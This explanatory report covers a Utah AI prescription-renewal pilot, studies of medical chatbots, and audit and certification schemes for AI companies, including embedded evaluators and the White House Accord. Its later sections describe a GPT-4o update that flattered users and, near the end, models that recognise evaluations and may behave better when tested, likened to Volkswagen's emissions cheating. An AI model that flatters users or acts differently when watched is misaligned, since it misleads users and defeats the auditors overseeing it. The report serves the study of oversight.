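Delay can also harm patients. The memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. The pilot may reduce that difficulty, but after three months the office had no robust evidence of a benefit because it had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later phases.

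Public criticism led the state to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the drug list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about several drugs. Both the company and outside clinicians had reviewed the list without removing flecainide. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the office proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, up-to-date blood tests and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group that discusses proposals before approval.

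Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the AI in Nolla's pilot is a medical device that needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Utah office says its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority, which leaves open whether Nolla needs that clearance.

### Why testing the model alone is not enough

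An AI that makes excellent decisions from a complete medical history can still make poor ones when it has only what a patient tells it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this difference at the University of Oxford in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from caring for themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

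| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. Many left out important details, and some did not use the chatbot's correct suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

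The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Today's models are far more capable and may ask better questions, so the percentages don't reliably predict how they would perform. Participants were also acting out a scenario, and people describing their own pain might mention different things. But even with a more capable model, a test that supplies all the facts cannot measure how well the model obtains them from a patient.

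Doctronic's design avoids some of these problems. The chatbot asks set questions instead of waiting for the patient to decide what matters, and the photograph and pharmacy record mean it relies less on the patient's memory. The patient also doesn't have to interpret a list of possible diagnoses. Patients can still forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or hide something to get their medicine.

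Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time when it has all the relevant facts and 60% when one is missing, and that one patient in ten leaves something out. Its overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 94%. About two-thirds of its errors come from the incomplete histories, and a reviewing doctor is least likely to notice these. If a patient on a blood thinner doesn't mention taking ibuprofen, the record looks safe to the doctor too.

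Doctronic's 97% agreement rate doesn't measure how often the AI missed something important, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. To measure that too, the state could have a doctor interview a random sample of patients without seeing the chatbot's record, then compare the two histories.

### What makes the decisions checkable

The agreement does not cover Doctronic's general health chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million conversations when the company made its proposal to Utah. The same kind of review would be much harder for those conversations. One about a headache may contain a dozen pieces of advice, and a reviewer cannot easily tell whether the advice as a whole was right or what the user did next.

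A renewal ends in one decision, to renew or to refer, so a doctor can agree or disagree with it and the state can count the results. The drug list limits what reviewers need to know and lets them remove a risky drug without stopping the whole pilot. The system logs each step so reviewers can trace a mistake. A doctor who must approve a prescription before it goes out can also stop a mistake from reaching the patient.

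The record of what happens to patients afterwards is weaker. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who has a serious bleed may go to a hospital where the staff don't know about the pilot, and Doctronic may not find out. Similarly, staff at clinics with a Therac-25 often did not hear about accidents at other clinics. Linking renewals to hospital records would catch more of these cases. This matters most in the final phase, when doctors review only 5 to 10% of Doctronic's renewals each month.

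## Audits and certificates for AI companies and their models

Doctors in Utah can check an AI's prescription renewals because each one ends in a single decision. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions on any subject, and people could review only a tiny share of its conversations. Most schemes for checking such systems therefore examine things like the company's procedures or the model's behaviour in tests.

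The table compares five schemes, two of which belong to the European Union's AI Act. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September 2026.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who does the checking | Who pays | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
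| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | A certification company, from records and interviews | The company | That the company has a certificate, and for which activities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A product | Usually the product's own provider | The provider | A CE mark and, for many systems, an entry in a public database |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A model and the developer's safety work | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | The developer and the Commission, each for its own work | A summary of the training data |
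| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Models, training and safety decisions | A small outside team with broad access | Anthropic pays some evaluators, and others may fund part of their own work | Published reports, with redactions |
| White House Accord | A company's controls on its models | An external auditor | The company that hires the auditor | Whatever the company or auditor publishes, since the reports go to a board committee |

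### A certificate for how a company manages AI

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its development or use of AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI, consider how the AI could affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, covering matters such as data and suppliers, and the organisation must explain which ones it applies.

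An outside auditor reads records and interviews staff to check that the company follows its procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. In 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the certifiers.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced in January 2025 that the American firm Schellman had certified its AI management system. Customers could tell from the certificate that Anthropic had a procedure for assessing risks, but not how often Claude's answers were right. The standard sets no minimum accuracy. One company could require 99% accuracy before releasing a medical chatbot and another only 80%, and both could pass if they had assessed the risks and followed their own rules.

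A sound management system can prevent harm. If AECL had properly recorded and investigated the first burns from the Therac-25, it might have found the software faults before more patients died. But a chatbot user who reads "ISO certified" could easily think the certificate covers the chatbot's answers rather than the company's management system.

### What the EU checks

The AI Act regulates many systems according to their use. It treats AI as high-risk if, for example, employers use it to screen job applicants, banks use it to decide who gets a loan, or it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security.

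For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, including hiring and credit, providers assess their own systems. In ISO/IEC terminology, the result is a declaration, not a certificate. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need their approval, such as many medical devices. The CE mark is the same in both cases, but if an outside body was involved, a four-digit number beside the mark identifies it, which few users would know to look for.

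The Act requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. This gives the buyer some of the information that Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees found missing from the Digital Trust Label. However, the buyer is often an employer or a bank, and applicants the system rejects may never see the instructions.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards providers were supposed to follow.

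A chatbot for everyday questions is not usually high-risk. The model behind it comes under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers that follow a voluntary code of practice must also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

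Developers don't receive a certificate for meeting these requirements, but the Commission can enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How much an auditor can confirm

Outsiders also need to know how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company's claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this:

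- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess the company as a whole.
- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** go further, but nobody can carry them out yet. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to affect their findings.

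They recommend AAL-1 for developers of advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

These assurance levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, whether its findings are good or bad. The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, by contrast, limit how often a system may fail. An excellent audit at AAL-2 could still find that a model is dangerous. If a company printed only "AAL-2" on its website, many users would probably think it meant a safer chatbot.

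Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine models that a company uses only internally, because a model can do damage before outsiders have access to it.

The proposal has nearly 50 listed authors, some of whom work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They could gain from the demand for audits that the proposal would create. Its safeguards for independence therefore deserve close scrutiny, but the distinction between its levels would still help readers of any audit.

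### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

At first, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's safety reports from outside the company. In March, for example, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had shared the unredacted report and other materials with METR.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the largest banks.

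*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the terms of access to Anthropic for METR, a third-party evaluator. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not see customer data or communications with lawyers, and they normally do not see the design of the models. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may disclose how much access it actually received. Anthropic's other evaluators are at an earlier stage, with less access and weaker rights to publish.

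METR's work so far shows why access matters. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's August risk report under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto or redact the text. METR said Anthropic made no redactions and that their exchanges did not change METR's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of 15 July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. Unpublished evidence also convinced METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version of the report suggested.

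An independent evaluator's review supported Anthropic's conclusion but gave much less support to the company's reasons for it. Someone who read only that the evaluator agreed with Anthropic would have missed this difference.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

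OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. "Embedded" can therefore describe quite different amounts of access, and an assurance level could make clear how much access an evaluator has.

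### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's Elon Musk signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September. Each company promised to introduce "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

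The controls are partly a response to a series of security incidents. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which led to a class action against OpenAI. Under the accord, companies are supposed to monitor what their models can do and prevent the models from hacking other systems.

The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

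| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

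Oddly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards that an audit would check. Those standards are also internal, so auditors could check six companies against six different lists. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Hiring auditors early could still be useful if they help expose gaps in the plans. But an auditor who helps write a company's standards and then checks the company against them is partly assessing their own work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor will need much more exact requirements, such as which systems a model may use and how quickly staff must learn of a breach.

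### Conflicts of interest

Boeing paid the employees who approved parts of its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. AI companies have a similar problem with outside evaluators, because an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet.

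Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It is discussing trials in which nonprofits such as METR would pay for some of the work themselves. That would remove one conflict of interest, but an organisation that relies on donations may not be able to afford to examine every large developer.

Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the AI industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

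METR's October review partly answers the first point, since an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably not have questioned whether its methods could detect a high risk. Gyges also wrote a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. The objection about access is stronger, because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily may be able to end their access after a critical report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiner.

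Some critics have the opposite worry. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people consider advanced AI extremely dangerous. Some readers may therefore suspect an evaluator of exaggerating the danger, while others suspect it of protecting the company. These suspicions matter because seals seem to work mainly on people who trust the issuer. Having several evaluators with different backgrounds and funding sources would help, especially if they reached the same conclusion.

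Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs the firm that certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 and has a commercial interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the one that oversees accountants of listed companies in the United States, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

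### Certifying good results instead of good procedures

A company can follow a careful procedure and still release a bad product. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for a new kind of certificate. The paper distinguishes responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal process, from trustworthy AI, which concerns how the product affects its users. An independent certifier would verify trustworthiness by looking for evidence of benefit as well as harm.

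One argument for audits and certificates draws on Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. A company that spends heavily on safety looks much like one that only advertises it. Publishing more information does not fully solve this, because a company that documents its model's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and people who might sue, while a company that says little avoids that risk. Investors cannot easily tell which companies are safer either. In a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

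An outcome certificate needs an agreed way to measure outcomes. A certifier could test a medical chatbot by repeating the Oxford experiment, which used written medical scenarios and exposed failures that tests of the models alone had missed. But when people consult a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, it is much less clear what a good result would be or when to measure it.

Even basic tests are hard to compare. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that evaluators use inconsistent methods and that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A certificate for the model alone may therefore be a poor guide to a product built on it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should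 see or how they should report it.

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems with cryptography. For example, a company could prove that the model answering the public is the one an auditor tested, without revealing the model itself. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don’t Trust the Process* that such techniques rest on unexamined assumptions and leave loopholes for dishonest companies. A valid proof that the two models match would not show that the auditor had chosen sensible tests, so it could lead people to trust the product more without addressing their main concern.

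Process certificates are still useful when the outcomes of concern are rare catastrophes, because no one can wait for enough of them to estimate their rate. Aviation standards rely on careful development for the same reason, but they draw on decades of accident investigations. AI companies have much less evidence about which procedures prevent which failures.

### Voluntary promises and law

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball and by Rugaber and colleagues, argues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, also questions putting so much faith in self-policing.

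The best argument for voluntary schemes is that they can start quickly. Evaluators began work a month after Anthropic promised to admit them, whereas the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI by more than a year. Detailed laws can also become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had already helped make an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete.

A law can set who must be checked and what happens if they refuse, and leave the technical details to standards that experts update. Aviation works roughly this way. A voluntary scheme doesn't cover companies that never join, and a signatory can leave when an audit becomes inconvenient. The accord leaves open whether its steps could later become law. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

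Voluntary promises can have some legal force in the meantime. A company that advertises audits it never had could face the same charge of deception that the US Federal Trade Commission brought against TRUSTe. However, Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could also require audits of the AI they buy, and that insurers could make clear which AI risks they cover. Clear insurance terms would give companies a financial reason to seek an audit that insurers trust.

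### Models that change after the audit

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, after many complaints. The model's name had not changed, so a certificate for "GPT-4o" would have seemed to cover the faulty version too.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI came to release a model that flattered users too much. The company had changed several things in training, including giving some weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, and together the changes seem to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers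 said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released the model anyway.

Users noticed this change because it was large. They might have taken much longer to notice a smaller one, as in the experiment with scratched phone screens.

Audits are slow compared with AI development. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report more than three months after the date its conclusion applied to. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so a more capable model could undermine that conclusion even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

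Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding expire automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated tests to watch for smaller changes. The certificate would be updated to show which findings still hold.

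The FDA has a related answer for medical devices. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. For AI software, the plan has three parts:

1. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make.
2. It explains how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results a new version must achieve.
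3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will control the risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Suppose an app detects 90% of melanomas. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on new photographs if the new version still detects at least 90% in a fresh set of cases and raises no more false alarms than before. Using the app for a different disease would need a separate approval.

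Each update has to be compared with the version the FDA approved. If the rule allowed each update to score one percentage point below the previous one, twelve monthly updates could lower the app's score from 90% to 78%.

Under the EU's AI Act, a major change to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, but a system that keeps learning after its release can change in ways the provider specified in advance without a new one.

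A change control plan suits a device with one purpose and a clear measure of success. It would be harder to write for a chatbot, because an update meant to improve its tone can also affect its medical advice, its code and its response to an angry user. Such a plan would have stopped the GPT-4o update only if it had included a test for flattery. Without one, it could still have limited the damage by requiring OpenAI to release updates gradually, to treat experts' doubts as a reason to wait, and to restore the old version if complaints passed a set level.

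### Systems that behave differently in tests

An audit can also fail because a system behaves well only while someone is testing it. For years, laboratories measured cars' emissions on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen deliberately equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected this test from clues such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. The software switched the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

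The laboratory tests accurately measured how the cars behaved in the laboratory, so repeating them would have produced the same reassuring results. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. American regulators investigated the difference, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

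The EU then added a road test to its approval of new car models and made it compulsory in September 2017. The road test is less exact than the laboratory test, but regulators accepted it because it was harder to cheat. Traffic, hills and weather make each drive different, so software cannot detect the test simply by matching the drive to a known pattern. At first the rules allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides during the road test, partly to allow for measurement error.

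AI models can recognise tests too, and nobody has to program them to do so, as they may learn the signs of an artificial task during training. In system cards for new models in 2026, developers reported that models sometimes showed signs of recognising that they were being evaluated, in some cases more often than earlier versions. An auditor cannot assume that a model behaves the same way when it recognises a test as it would elsewhere, although it may.

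A long series of clean tests can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 3,000 tests, it would have a 5% chance of passing them all. If it recognised 90% of them, only the other 300 would be informative, and its chance of passing them all would be 74%. Applying the 3/*n* rule to all 3,000 tests would put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in 1,000, but the 300 informative tests would support a limit of only one in 100. If the model recognised every test, more tests of the same kind would add no evidence.

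Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that testing before release cannot be enough, and note that METR agrees. The closest equivalent of a road test is to examine what a model does in real use while protecting users' privacy. Auditors could randomly sample tasks the model has performed for customers, give it similar tasks in an evaluation and compare the results. If the model breaks rules in real work but not in the evaluation, the evaluation is not measuring what it should.

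The researchers in West Virginia didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. Anyone can likewise question a public chatbot, but only the company has records of how it behaves with other users and can run the models it has not released. An outside auditor can examine those records and models only if the company agrees or the law requires it to provide access.
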